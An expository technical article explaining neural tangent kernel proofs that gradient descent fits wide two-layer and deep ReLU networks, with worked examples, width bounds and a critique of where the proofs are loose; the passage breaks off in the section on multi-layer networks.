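# Over-parameterised ReLU networks that provably fit and generalise: the neural tangent kernel proofs and their limits

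## Why wide networks were a puzzle, and what a tangent kernel is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Its neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron applies an activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs. In most of the work described here, that function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training means choosing the weights so that the outputs match the labels of n examples. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. A network with more weights than training examples is over-parameterised. From 2018 on, several groups proved that gradient descent brings very wide, over-parameterised ReLU networks to zero training error and, under further conditions, that the trained networks also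 do well on new examples. Their proofs all use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to approximate the network with a much simpler model that is linear in its weights.

### Two things that needed explaining

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) prompted these theorems. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on a copy of the data with random labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Without regularisation (penalties and other devices to discourage overfitting), it classified 85.75% of new images correctly after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about what guessing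 achieves. A plain network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons fitted 99.34% of the random labels. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and error on new data by the richness of the class of functions that the method can choose from. One measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can fit random plus-or-minus-one labels. If the class can fit nearly all of them, its complexity is close to 1, the maximum, and the bound is uninformative. The number of weights doesn't explain the error on new data either, since it was the same in both runs while the error on new images went from about 14% to 90%. Regularisation is not a sufficient explanation, because turning on two standard regularisers raised the Inception network's accuracy on new images when trained on true labels only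 from 85.75% to 89.05%.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that no refinement of such bounds can rescue them when labels are noisy. If even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new cases, then a network with zero training error has a gap of at least q, however much data it was trained on, so no bound on the gap can fall below q. The classical theorems remain true, but their conditions fail here. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) finds little consensus on whether the success of over-parameterised models is surprising, and points out that non-parametric statistics had worked with models of unlimited size for decades.

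The other difficulty is explaining why training succeeds. Suitable weights are easily shown to exist, since Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that matches any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. But as Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) stress in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, this doesn't explain why gradient descent would find them. The training error of a ReLU network is not convex, so it may have local minima above the global minimum, and it is not smooth, because the ReLU has a kink at zero. According to Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, existing theory guaranteed only that training on such functions would converge to a stationary point, where the error can be far above zero. Success on random labels is even harder to explain,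 because the data contain no pattern to guide the search.

### The network in the theorems

Most of the theory starts from a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, which the literature calls a two-layer network:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r ReLU(w_r · x), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x has d coordinates and length 1. Each neuron has a weight vector w_r and an output weight a_r. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) sets each a_r to +1 or −1 with equal probability and keeps it fixed during training. Training changes only the md coordinates of the weight vectors, which start as independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation κ, the initialisation scale. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a moderate size as the width m grows.

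Gradient descent works on the squared loss

Φ(W) = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)²,

where W collects all the w_r. With step size η, one step changes each neuron by

w_r(k+1) − w_r(k) = −η (a_r/√m) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) 1{w_r(k) · x_i ≥ 0} x_i.

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the neuron is on for input x_i and 0 when it is off. Together, these values form the activation pattern. Training error is the loss on the n examples; error on new data is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The problem remains hard when the a_r are frozen and the w_r are trained, because the loss is still non-convex and non-smooth. It would be convex if the w_r were frozen and the a_r trained instead.

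### Kernel regression

Kernel regression is an older method that shares the power to fit anything, and its training is fully understood. Suppose a fixed rule turns each input x into a list of p numbers, its features φ(x), with p larger than n. The model is g(x) = θ · φ(x), linear in its weights θ, so the squared loss is a convex bowl. If gradient descent starts at θ = 0, every step adds some multiple of the training examples' feature vectors. The solution must then have the form θ = Σ_j α_j φ(x_j), and the demand that g(x_i) = y_i for every training example reduces to n equations in n unknowns:

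K α = y, where K_ij = φ(x_i) · φ(x_j).

The features enter only through inner products. The function k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) is the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, and the matrix K of its values on all pairs of training inputs is the Gram matrix. The prediction for a new input x is Σ_j α_j k(x, x_j), a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. Because only the inner products matter, the list of features can be infinite.

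A Gram matrix never has negative eigenvalues. If its smallest eigenvalue is above zero, the equations have a solution for every choice of y, including random labels. When training takes very small steps, the vector of remaining errors r obeys dr/dt = −K r, so the part of r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). The part with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly, so that eigenvalue sets a minimum rate at which the errors shrink.

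Fitting the training data does not guarantee good performance on new data. Among all the θ that fit the data, gradient descent from zero picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, but this preference does not by itself explain good performance. Zhang and colleagues solved the linear system for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got 1.2% test error with a solution of norm about 220. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the test error but raised the norm to 390, so a smaller norm does not always indicate a better kernel. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue more broadly that calling such a norm "simplicity" hides the lack of any theorem linking it to performance. That criticism is strongest when comparing different kernels. For a fixed kernel, the functions below a given norm form a class to which classical bounds apply, and some of the later proofs use this fact.

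### From the network to its tangent kernel

A trained network has no fixed features, but it nearly does if its weights stay close to where they began. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, replace the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights W(0):

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W(0)) + ∇f(x; W(0)) · (W − W(0)),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights. The right-hand side is linear in W, though still a curved function of x. Apart from the constant starting output, it is the model of the previous paragraphs with features φ(x) = ∇f(x; W(0)). Its kernel, the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, is the neural tangent kernel.

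The same object appears without any approximation. Let u_i be the network's output on training input x_i. Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps the weights move according to dW/dt = −Σ_j (u_j − y_j) ∇f(x_j), and the chain rule gives

du_i/dt = ∇f(x_i) · dW/dt = −Σ_j H_ij(t) (u_j − y_j), with H_ij(t) = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j).

This is the equation of kernel regression, except that the matrix H(t) depends on the current weights and may drift. For the two-layer network the gradient with respect to w_r is (a_r/√m) 1{w_r · x ≥ 0} x. Since a_r² = 1, the sum over neurons collapses to

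H_ij = (x_i · x_j) × (the share of neurons that are on for both x_i and x_j).

The weights influence H only through the activation patterns, so the matrix changes only when neurons switch on or off.

A rough estimate suggests why few neurons flip in a wide network. Each neuron's gradient carries a factor 1/√m, so a neuron moves a distance of order 1/√m during training. Together, the m neurons still change the output by an amount of order (1/√m) × m × (1/√m) = 1, enough to fit the labels. A neuron flips on input x only if w_r · x began within that small distance of zero, which is true of only a small share of neurons when the random weights are of ordinary size.

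Lee and colleagues measured the effect in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images. The relative change in the first and last layers' weights fell like one over the square root of the width, and the change in the kernel fell faster, close to one over the width. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the name lazy training for a model that behaves like its linearisation in this way. The name can mislead, since St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found experimentally that the change in each hidden neuron's activation vanishes as width grows, but the combined size of these changes over a layer does not.

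### The kernel at infinite width

As m grows, the share of neurons that are on for both inputs approaches the probability that a random Gaussian vector w has a non-negative product with each. Only the direction of w matters, so κ drops out. In the plane that contains x_i and x_j, the directions that switch a neuron on for one input fill a half-plane. If the inputs are at an angle θ, the two half-planes overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ out of a full turn of 2π. For inputs of length 1, cos θ = x_i · x_j, and the limiting Gram matrix is

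H∞_ij = x_i · x_j (π − arccos(x_i · x_j)) / 2π.

For two training inputs 60 degrees apart, each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix is 1 × π/(2π) = 1/2. Off the diagonal, x_1 · x_2 = 1/2 and the wedge is a third of the full turn, so each entry is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The matrix has eigenvalue 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 in the direction (1, 1), where the two labels agree, and 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 in the direction (1, −1), where they are opposite. The error component along (1, −1) therefore decays at half the rate of the component along (1, 1).

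The example also shows how the kernel interpolates between the two training inputs. A unit input halfway between them, 30 degrees from each, has a kernel value of about 0.361 with both. If both labels are 1, then α = (3/2, 3/2) and the prediction at the halfway input is about 1.08. If the labels are 1 and −1, the prediction is 0.

If the angle between the inputs shrinks to 0.1 radians, a little under 6 degrees, the off-diagonal entry rises to about 0.482 and the smaller eigenvalue falls to about 0.018. The network still fits opposite labels on these two points, but about eighteen times more slowly than at 60 degrees. At angle zero the eigenvalue must be zero, since no function can give one input two different values. For any number of inputs, Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, written λ0, is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. The result does not limit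 how close λ0 can be to zero.

### What the infinite-width theorem left open

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the kernel and proved two limit theorems for fully connected networks of any depth with all layers trained. At random initialisation, the kernel converges to a deterministic limit that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. The kernel stays at that limit during training, so with squared loss the network's output follows a linear differential equation. When the training error reaches zero, the average prediction over random starts equals that of kernel regression. Individual networks differ from this average by a random term that comes from the starting function and is zero on the training inputs. They also proved that, for networks with at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial activation,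 the limiting kernel is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere, so the limiting model can fit any labels on distinct inputs.

The theorem about training assumes that the widths go to infinity one layer at a time, that the training time is finite, and that the activation function has a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU. Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness condition only made the proof easier, and they used ReLU networks in their experiments. In a four-layer network, the kernel visibly grew over 200 training steps at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000.

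The infinite-width limit does not by itself guarantee anything about a finite network. A finite-width proof needs an explicit m beyond which H(0) is close to H∞. In the 60-degree example with 1,000 neurons, random initialisation typically moves the off-diagonal entry about 0.007 away from 1/6. With n inputs, the errors in all the entries must together be small enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue away from zero. The proof must then show that H stays close to H∞ throughout training, however long training lasts, with finite steps and an activation function whose slope jumps. Du and colleagues did this for two-layer ReLU networks, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues did it for many layers. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) extended the comparison to new inputs in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*. They proved that if a ReLU network is wide enough and its starting output is suitably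 small, the fully trained network's prediction at any given test point is, with high probability, within a chosen ε of kernel regression's.

The difficult part of the proof is a circular dependence. The kernel stays nearly constant only if the weights move little, the weights move little only if the error falls fast, and the error falls fast only if the kernel stays nearly constant. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives the full argument for two-layer networks in the proof-checking language Lean, and resolves the circularity by considering the first moment at which the weights could leave a small region around their initial values. The theorem covers smooth activations such as tanh but not the ReLU, and for 16 training inputs its conditions require more than 10^15 neurons. For the ReLU, the argument has to control how many neurons switch on or off.

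## Proof that gradient descent fits the data: two layers

*Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018) gave the earliest finite-width proof discussed here. The inputs have length 1 and fall into C classes, each of which is a mixture of l components. For example, in a set of handwritten digits, the class "1" has one component for each common way of writing the digit. Components from different classes lie at least a distance Δ apart, and no component is wider than Δ/(8l). The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Li and Liang proved that a width polynomial in C, l, 1/Δ and 1/ε is enough for the trained network to misclassify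 at most a fraction ε of new inputs, with high probability.

The proof compares the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient", computed as if every neuron kept its initial on-or-off state. Each step moves a neuron at most a distance of order η, the learning rate, so after t steps only neurons that began within about ηt of their switching point can have flipped. For all the others, the two gradients coincide. Unless the classification error is already small, the pseudo gradient is large for a good share of the neurons. The loss therefore keeps falling as long as the two gradients agree on most neurons.

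That agreement eventually ends, which limits the result. In the simplest case, where each component is a single point and C, l and 1/Δ are constants, reaching error ε takes about 1/(ηmε²) steps, while the agreement lasts for about ε/(η√m) steps. The agreement therefore lasts long enough only if m is at least of order 1/ε^6, ignoring logarithms. The proof would need about 10^12 neurons to guarantee an error of 1%, and it can't guarantee an error of exactly zero at any finite width. Du and colleagues removed this dependence on ε for the squared loss by using the fact that the gradients shrink as the error shrinks, which keeps the total movement of the weights bounded however long training lasts.

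### The theorem for squared loss

The setting is the two-layer network introduced above, with labels between −1 and 1. Du and colleagues started the trained weights at κ = 1, and Arora and colleagues restated the theorem for any κ up to 1. Suppose that λ0, the smallest eigenvalue of H∞, is positive, and that

m ≥ A n^6 / (λ0^4 κ² δ³) and η ≤ B λ0 / n²,

where A and B are constants. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, every step of gradient descent satisfies

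Φ(W(k+1)) ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2) Φ(W(k)).

The loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, which is called linear convergence. Dividing the loss by 1,000 takes about 14/(ηλ0) steps, which is of order n²/λ0² at the largest permitted step size. This number does not depend on the network's width, and the same width suffices for any target accuracy.

Each diagonal entry of H∞ is 1/2, so its n eigenvalues average 1/2 and the smallest, λ0, is at most 1/2. Even for the most favourable data, the condition therefore requires m to be at least 16 n^6, leaving aside the constant A and the factors involving κ and δ.

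### How the errors change in one step

Let u(k) be the vector of the network's outputs on the n training inputs after k steps. One step changes the output on input x_i by

u_i(k+1) − u_i(k) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r [ReLU(w_r(k+1) · x_i) − ReLU(w_r(k) · x_i)].

If neuron r is on for x_i both before and after the step, the bracket equals (w_r(k+1) − w_r(k)) · x_i. If the neuron is off both times, the bracket is zero. In either case the output is linear in the change of the weights. Inserting the gradient step for w_r and summing over the neurons then gives −η Σ_j H_ij(k) (u_j(k) − y_j), where H(k) is the tangent kernel's matrix at the current weights. Only neurons that flip during the step break this formula. With their contribution collected in a vector e(k), the errors obey

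u(k+1) − y = (I − ηH(k)) (u(k) − y) + e(k),

where I is the identity matrix. With a constant H and no e(k), this would be kernel regression trained by gradient descent.

The correction e(k) is small when few neurons can flip. The ReLU never changes faster than its input, so a flipping neuron alters the output by no more than the length of its own step, times 1/√m. Writing ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector v, the total satisfies

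‖e(k)‖ ≤ (2η√n/m) × (number of neuron-input pairs that can flip) × ‖u(k) − y‖.

If the smallest eigenvalue of H(k) stays above λ0/2 and few pairs can flip, the errors shrink at the claimed rate. The rest of the proof shows that both conditions hold at every step.

### The kernel at the start

Each entry of H(0) is an average over m independent random neurons, and its mean is the corresponding entry of H∞. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can be from its mean. Applying it to all n² entries shows that, with probability 1 − δ, every entry is within √(log(2n²/δ)/(2m)) of its mean.

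The proof needs a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H(0). Replacing one symmetric matrix with another shifts each eigenvalue by at most the norm of their difference, which is the largest factor by which the difference can stretch a vector. This norm is at most the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the n × n matrix H(0) − H∞, the Frobenius norm is at most n times the largest entry in absolute value. A width of order n² log(n/δ)/λ0² therefore keeps the norm of H(0) − H∞ below λ0/4, so the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least 3λ0/4.

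For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, where λ0 = 1/3, this bound requires about 1,260 neurons at δ = 0.1, so the start of training accounts for only a small part of the total width needed for the proof.

### Few neurons can flip if none moves far

Suppose no neuron ever moves further than R from its starting weights. Because x_i has length 1, the product w_r · x_i then changes by at most R, so neuron r can flip on x_i only if its starting value w_r(0) · x_i lies between −R and R. That starting value is Gaussian with standard deviation κ, so the probability that it falls in this range is at most 2R/(√(2π) κ), or about 0.8 R/κ.

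This condition involves only the starting weights. The trained weights depend on the random start in a complicated way, so a proof can't treat them as independent of it. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every neuron that a movement of length R could flip, whether or not gradient descent flips it.

An entry H_ij changes by at most the share of neurons that flip on x_i or on x_j, which on average is no more than about 1.6 R/κ. Summing over all n² entries gives an expected total change of at most 1.6 n² R/κ. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor 1/δ with probability at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

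‖H(k) − H(0)‖ ≤ 1.6 n² R / (κδ).

The drift stays below λ0/4 if R is at most a small constant times κδλ0/n². Combined with the bound at the start of training, this keeps the smallest eigenvalue of H(k) above λ0/2.

### Fast decay keeps the movement small

In each step, each of the n examples adds a term proportional to its current error to the update of neuron r's weights. The weight vector therefore moves a distance of at most (η/√m) Σ_i |u_i(k) − y_i|, which is at most (η√n/√m) ‖u(k) − y‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

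Suppose now that the loss has shrunk by the factor 1 − ηλ0/2 at every step so far. The length of the error vector has then shrunk by at least 1 − ηλ0/4 each time, and the steps of neuron r add up to no more than a geometric series:

‖w_r(k) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ (η√n/√m) × 4/(ηλ0) × ‖u(0) − y‖ = 4√n ‖u(0) − y‖ / (√m λ0).

The step size cancels because smaller steps require proportionally more of them. Each of the n initial errors is of constant order on average, so ‖u(0) − y‖ is typically of order √n, and Markov's inequality bounds it by order √(n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Every neuron therefore stays within a distance of order n/(√m λ0 √δ) of its start throughout training. Li and Liang's bound on the same movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, which is why the width they require depends on the target error.

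### Closing the loop

The limit on flips depends on the limit on movement, and vice versa. Induction over the steps removes this circularity, because the weights after step k + 1 depend only on the errors at steps 0 to k.

Suppose the loss has fallen at the promised rate up to step k. By the geometric series, every neuron is then within a distance R′ of its start, and it stays there through the next update. If the width is large enough that R′ is smaller than the permitted R, few neurons can have flipped, and the smallest eigenvalue of H(k) is above λ0/2. Squaring the recursion for the errors gives

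‖u(k+1) − y‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + c η n² R/(κδ) + c η n^(3/2) R/(κδ) + η² n²) ‖u(k) − y‖²,

where c is a constant. The two terms with R come from neurons that can flip, and the bound on R keeps them below a small fraction of ηλ0. The last term comes from the finite length of the step, and η ≤ B λ0/n² makes it equally small. What remains is at most 1 − ηλ0/2, so the loss falls at the promised rate in step k + 1 as well. At step 0 there is nothing to prove, and the induction then covers every later step.

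With infinitesimal steps, the same argument works by contradiction, as in Zhu's computer-checked proof. Suppose some neuron reaches distance R, and consider the first time this happens. Up to that time the kernel was stable and the loss fell fast, so the neuron can have travelled at most R′. Since R′ is less than R, no neuron can reach distance R.

Du and colleagues also proved a version for infinitesimal steps in which the output weights a_r are also trained. The errors then satisfy the same equation with H(t) + G(t) in place of H(t), where G(t) is the Gram matrix of the neurons' activations. Gram matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so adding G(t) cannot slow training down. The required width grows only by a logarithmic factor.

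### Where n^6 comes from, and where the proof is wasteful

Substituting the movement bound for R in the drift bound shows that the kernel drifts by at most an amount of order

n³ / (√m λ0 κ δ^(3/2)).

This has to stay below a fraction of λ0, so √m must be at least of order n³/(λ0² κ δ^(3/2)). The bound is on √m because the drift falls only as 1/√m. Squaring it shows that m must be at least of order n⁶/(λ0⁴ κ² δ³).

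| Factor in the condition on √m | Origin |
|---|---|
| n² | Adding up the changes in all n² entries of H |
| n | √n from the combined pull of n examples on one neuron, √n from the size of the starting errors |
| 1/λ0² | One factor from the duration of training, one from the drift that the proof can tolerate |
| 1/κ | The share of neurons that start close to switching |
| 1/δ^(3/2) | Markov's inequality, used once for the flips and once for the starting errors |

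For the two inputs at 60 degrees, n^6/λ0^4 is 64 × 81 = 5,184, and δ = 0.1 multiplies this by 1,000. With κ = 1 and infinitesimal steps, the bounds above give A as about 240, so the required width is roughly 1.2 billion neurons for two data points. If the inputs are only 0.1 radians apart, λ0 falls to 0.018 and the required width exceeds 10^14.

Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof clean, and they expected others to reduce the width it requires. Several steps in the proof use very loose bounds.

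The step that increases the required width most is bounding the norm of H(k) − H(0) by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If every entry changes by at most ρ, the norm is at most nρ, while the sum can be n²ρ. Du and colleagues use the sum because they rely on Markov's inequality, which bounds only the average entry. But the flips on a given input are independent across neurons, so Hoeffding's inequality would bound all the entries simultaneously. That change alone would lower the n^6 in the required width to n^4 and replace most of the dependence on the failure probability δ with a logarithm. The current proof requires 1,000 times the width to reduce δ from 10% to 1%.

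The proof bounds a neuron's movement as if the gradients from all n examples pointed in the same direction. This can happen only if the inputs are nearly parallel, which makes λ0 close to zero and the theorem weak anyway. The worst case therefore cannot occur when λ0 is well above zero, but the proof assumes it for every λ0. If the inputs are orthogonal, the norm of a neuron's total gradient is at most ‖u(k) − y‖/√m, which is smaller than the proof's bound by a factor of √n.

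The proof also assumes the worst case for the labels by treating the whole error as if it decayed at the slowest rate, which would happen if the label vector pointed along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ0. In the 60-degree example this is correct for the labels 1 and −1, but with two equal labels the error decays twice as fast and the neurons move less. Arora and colleagues later replaced the single rate with one that depends on the labels.

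The theorem also requires a very small step size, of order λ0/n². For a fixed kernel matrix, gradient descent is stable whenever η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue of H∞ is at most the sum of its diagonal entries, n/2, so any step size below 4/n would be stable.

The theorem holds despite this waste, because it gives only a sufficient width, and narrower networks may also fit the data. Du and colleagues tested the mechanism by running 100 passes of gradient descent on 1,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with random Gaussian labels. In wider networks, a smaller share of the activation patterns changed and the maximum distance moved by any neuron was smaller, as the proof predicts. The loss also fell faster in wider networks, which the theorem does not predict, since its guaranteed rate is the same at every width. Du and colleagues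 suggest that this happens because a more stable kernel has a larger smallest eigenvalue. For n = 1,000, the theorem requires at least 1.6 × 10^19 neurons, so the experiment supports the direction of the effects but cannot test the bound.

Li and Liang had made similar measurements on synthetic data with ten classes of two components each. Fewer than 10% of the activation patterns changed, and the weights moved by less than 10% of their starting norm, while test accuracy reached 100%. On MNIST the effects were weaker but became clearer as the width increased. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) describes later proofs that need far fewer neurons.

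### Why non-parallel inputs are enough

Du and colleagues' proof that λ0 is positive when no two inputs are parallel rests on the ReLU's switching behaviour. For any coefficients α_1, …, α_n,

Σ_ij α_i α_j H∞_ij = E ‖Σ_i α_i x_i 1{w · x_i ≥ 0}‖²,

where E is the average over a random Gaussian vector w. The right-hand side is never negative. It is zero only if the sum inside the norm, call it V(w), vanishes for almost every w. To prove that λ0 is positive, one has to show that this forces every α_i to be zero.

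The vectors w with w · x_i = 0 form a hyperplane. A neuron with weights w is on for x_i on one side of it and off on the other. If no two inputs are parallel, the n hyperplanes are all different. Any two of them meet only in a set of lower dimension, so the hyperplane of x_i contains a point z that lies on none of the others. As w crosses the hyperplane at z, the indicator for x_i jumps from 0 to 1 while every other indicator stays constant near z, so V(w) jumps by exactly α_i x_i. But V is zero on both sides, so α_i must be zero. The same argument applies to every input.

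The jump is essential. With a linear activation, the matrix would have entries x_i · x_j and rank at most d, so λ0 would be zero whenever there were more examples than input dimensions. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The proof doesn't cover two exactly opposite inputs, because they share a hyperplane, yet the kernel matrix for such a pair on its own has both eigenvalues equal to 1/2.

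A positive λ0 can still be tiny. The smallest eigenvalue of H∞ is at most that of the 2 × 2 block for the closest pair of inputs, which is about s/(2π) when the distance s between them is small. One pair of near-duplicates in a large dataset is enough to raise the required width, which grows as 1/λ0^4. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) gives a lower bound for two-layer networks with inputs on the unit sphere in at least three dimensions. If the inputs are at least s apart, the eigenvalue is at least of order s² × (1 + d log(1/s)/log d)^(−3).

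The smallest eigenvalue, λ0, shrinks as the training set grows, because points on a sphere of fixed dimension crowd together as their number increases. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that it tends to zero, and that assuming it is positive can therefore be too restrictive. Because λ0 depends on n, the required width grows faster with the number of examples than the theorem's n^6 factor.

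### Tracking predictions or tracking weights

Du and colleagues track the n predictions and pay little attention to the shape of the loss as a function of the md weights. Li and Liang, and later Allen-Zhu and colleagues, study this function directly. They first prove that near the random initialisation the gradient is large whenever the loss is large, so training cannot stall. They then prove that a small step along the negative gradient lowers the loss.

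For the squared loss, the two approaches share a central inequality. The squared length of the gradient of Φ is exactly

‖∇Φ‖² = (u − y)ᵀ H (u − y) ≥ 2 λ_min(H) Φ,

where λ_min(H) is the smallest eigenvalue of H. A lower bound on that eigenvalue therefore is a lower bound on the gradient.

The approaches differ in how they obtain it. Li and Liang consider a neuron that starts close to the switching hyperplane of one training point and well away from those of the other classes. When the neuron crosses that hyperplane, the point's contribution to the gradient appears or disappears while the other classes' contributions stay the same, so the total gradient cannot be small on both sides. The proof that λ0 is positive uses the same jump. Li and Liang quantify it and get a large gradient for a share of neurons of order Δ/(Cl). Because the errors depend on the random weights, they have to prove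 this for all possible errors at once, which they do by covering the possibilities with a fine finite grid. Du and colleagues' proof is shorter partly because it uses an eigenvalue bound, which holds for all error vectors automatically.

Both styles of proof must handle the kink in the ReLU. Du and colleagues separate the neurons that can flip from those that cannot. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss is "semi-smooth", meaning that the usual estimate of the loss after a step holds with one extra term, which matters less as the width grows. They attribute most of the large polynomial factors in their theorem to this worst-case treatment of the kink.

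The weight-space proof extends more easily to other losses, because the errors follow a linear recursion only under the squared loss. Its condition on the data also uses the separation s, which anyone can measure directly, whereas Du and colleagues need an eigenvalue. The prediction-based proof describes training more exactly. It identifies H∞ as the matrix that governs the errors, and later calculations of training speed for particular labels start from this matrix.

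Du and colleagues stressed that the width their result requires does not depend on the target error, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues described the result as an extension of the training half of Li and Liang's theorem to the squared loss. They also objected to a claimed advantage in step size, because that advantage comes from the factor 1/√m in the definition of the network.

### The same guarantee for random labels

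The proof assumes nothing about the labels except a bound on their size, so the theorem applies equally to photographs with their true labels and to the same photographs with random ones. Zhang and colleagues observed that gradient descent can fit both, but that the error on new images is very different. The theorem explains only the first observation. It also doesn't distinguish the two cases by training time, since the guaranteed rate contains λ0, which depends only on the inputs. Arora and colleagues took both gaps as their starting point.

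Li and Liang's theorem covers new data and explains how the same network can fit arbitrary labels yet generalise when the data are structured. Treating each training example as its own component shows that a width polynomial in n and 1/s is enough to fit arbitrary labels. When the data come from a few well-separated components, the number of training steps depends on C, l and Δ and only logarithmically on the width, so the same very wide network stays close to its initialisation and classifies new inputs well.

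This result depends heavily on the assumption about the data. Two points from the same component are at most Δ/(8l) apart, while points from different classes are at least Δ apart. Once the training set contains one example from each component, copying the label of the nearest training example would classify every new input correctly. On such data, the theorem guarantees that a trained network approaches the accuracy of this much simpler method.

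## Proof that gradient descent fits the data: many layers

In a two-layer network, changing one hidden neuron's weights doesn't affect any other hidden neuron's output. In a deeper network it also changes the inputs to every later layer, which can switch more neurons on or off, and each layer may magnify the disturbance. If every layer doubled it, twenty layers would multiply it by about a million. A proof that allowed for such growth would need a width exponential in the number of layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that this growth doesn't occur in wide ReLU networks with suitable random weights, so a width polynomial in n and L is enough.

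### The network and the convergence theorems

The network computes

h_0 = ReLU(A x), h_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ h_(ℓ−1)) for ℓ = 1, …, L, and f(x) = B h_L.

Every h_ℓ is a vector of m neuron outputs. The entries of A and the W_ℓ start as independent Gaussians with variance 2/m, and those of B with variance 1/d_out, where d_out is the number of outputs. Training changes only W_1, …, W_L and leaves A and B fixed. Allen-Zhu and colleagues made this choice because training all the layers together can, at some scales of the weights, amount to training only the last one, which is a convex problem and would reveal little about deep networks. Their theorems also hold when every layer is trained.

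Each input has length 1, and its last coordinate is 1/√2, which gives the neurons of the input layer a random bias. Any two inputs are at least s apart. Two different inputs cannot be parallel, because they have the same positive last coordinate. This separation condition is therefore a quantitative version of the two-layer theorem's condition that no two inputs are parallel.

If m is at least d_out times a certain polynomial in n, L and 1/s, gradient descent brings the squared loss Φ below ε in a number of steps of order

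(n^6 L² / s²) log(1/ε).

The probability of failure falls faster than any power of 1/m, and the result does not depend on the input dimension d. Stochastic gradient descent with batches of b examples needs about n log² m / b times as many steps as full-batch gradient descent.

It is surprising that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε for stochastic gradient descent. Even on convex problems, it usually needs a number of steps proportional to a power of 1/ε, because the random choice of batch keeps disturbing the weights. Here, weights that fit all the examples also minimise the loss on every batch, so the disturbance shrinks to zero as the error does. The proof tracks the logarithm of the loss, which behaves like a random walk with a downward drift. The total drift is proportional to the number of steps, while the random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that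 number, so the drift eventually dominates.

### Two properties of the loss near the starting weights

Both convergence theorems follow from two statements about all weights within a distance ω of their initial values. The distance is the largest norm of the change in any W_ℓ, where the norm of a matrix is again the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

The gradient is large wherever the loss is large:

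c (s m / (d_out n²)) Φ(W) ≤ ‖∇Φ(W)‖² ≤ C (L n m / d_out) Φ(W),

with constants c and C. Inside the region, therefore, the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero, which rules out saddle points and bad local minima. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call the loss "almost convex" there, but the inequality does not make it convex.

A large gradient is not sufficient, because a step along it could overshoot. For a smooth function, the error of the linear prediction is at most proportional to the square of the step, so small enough steps always succeed. The ReLU breaks this rule. If a neuron's input is just below zero, its gradient is zero and predicts no change, yet a step of length t can raise its output by almost t. The error is then proportional to the step itself. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a weaker property, semi-smoothness, which allows for such errors. Leaving out constants and logarithms,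 a change W′ in the weights satisfies

Φ(W + W′) ≤ Φ(W) + ∇Φ(W) · W′ + ω^(1/3) L² √(nm/d_out) √Φ(W) ‖W′‖ + (n L² m / d_out) ‖W′‖².

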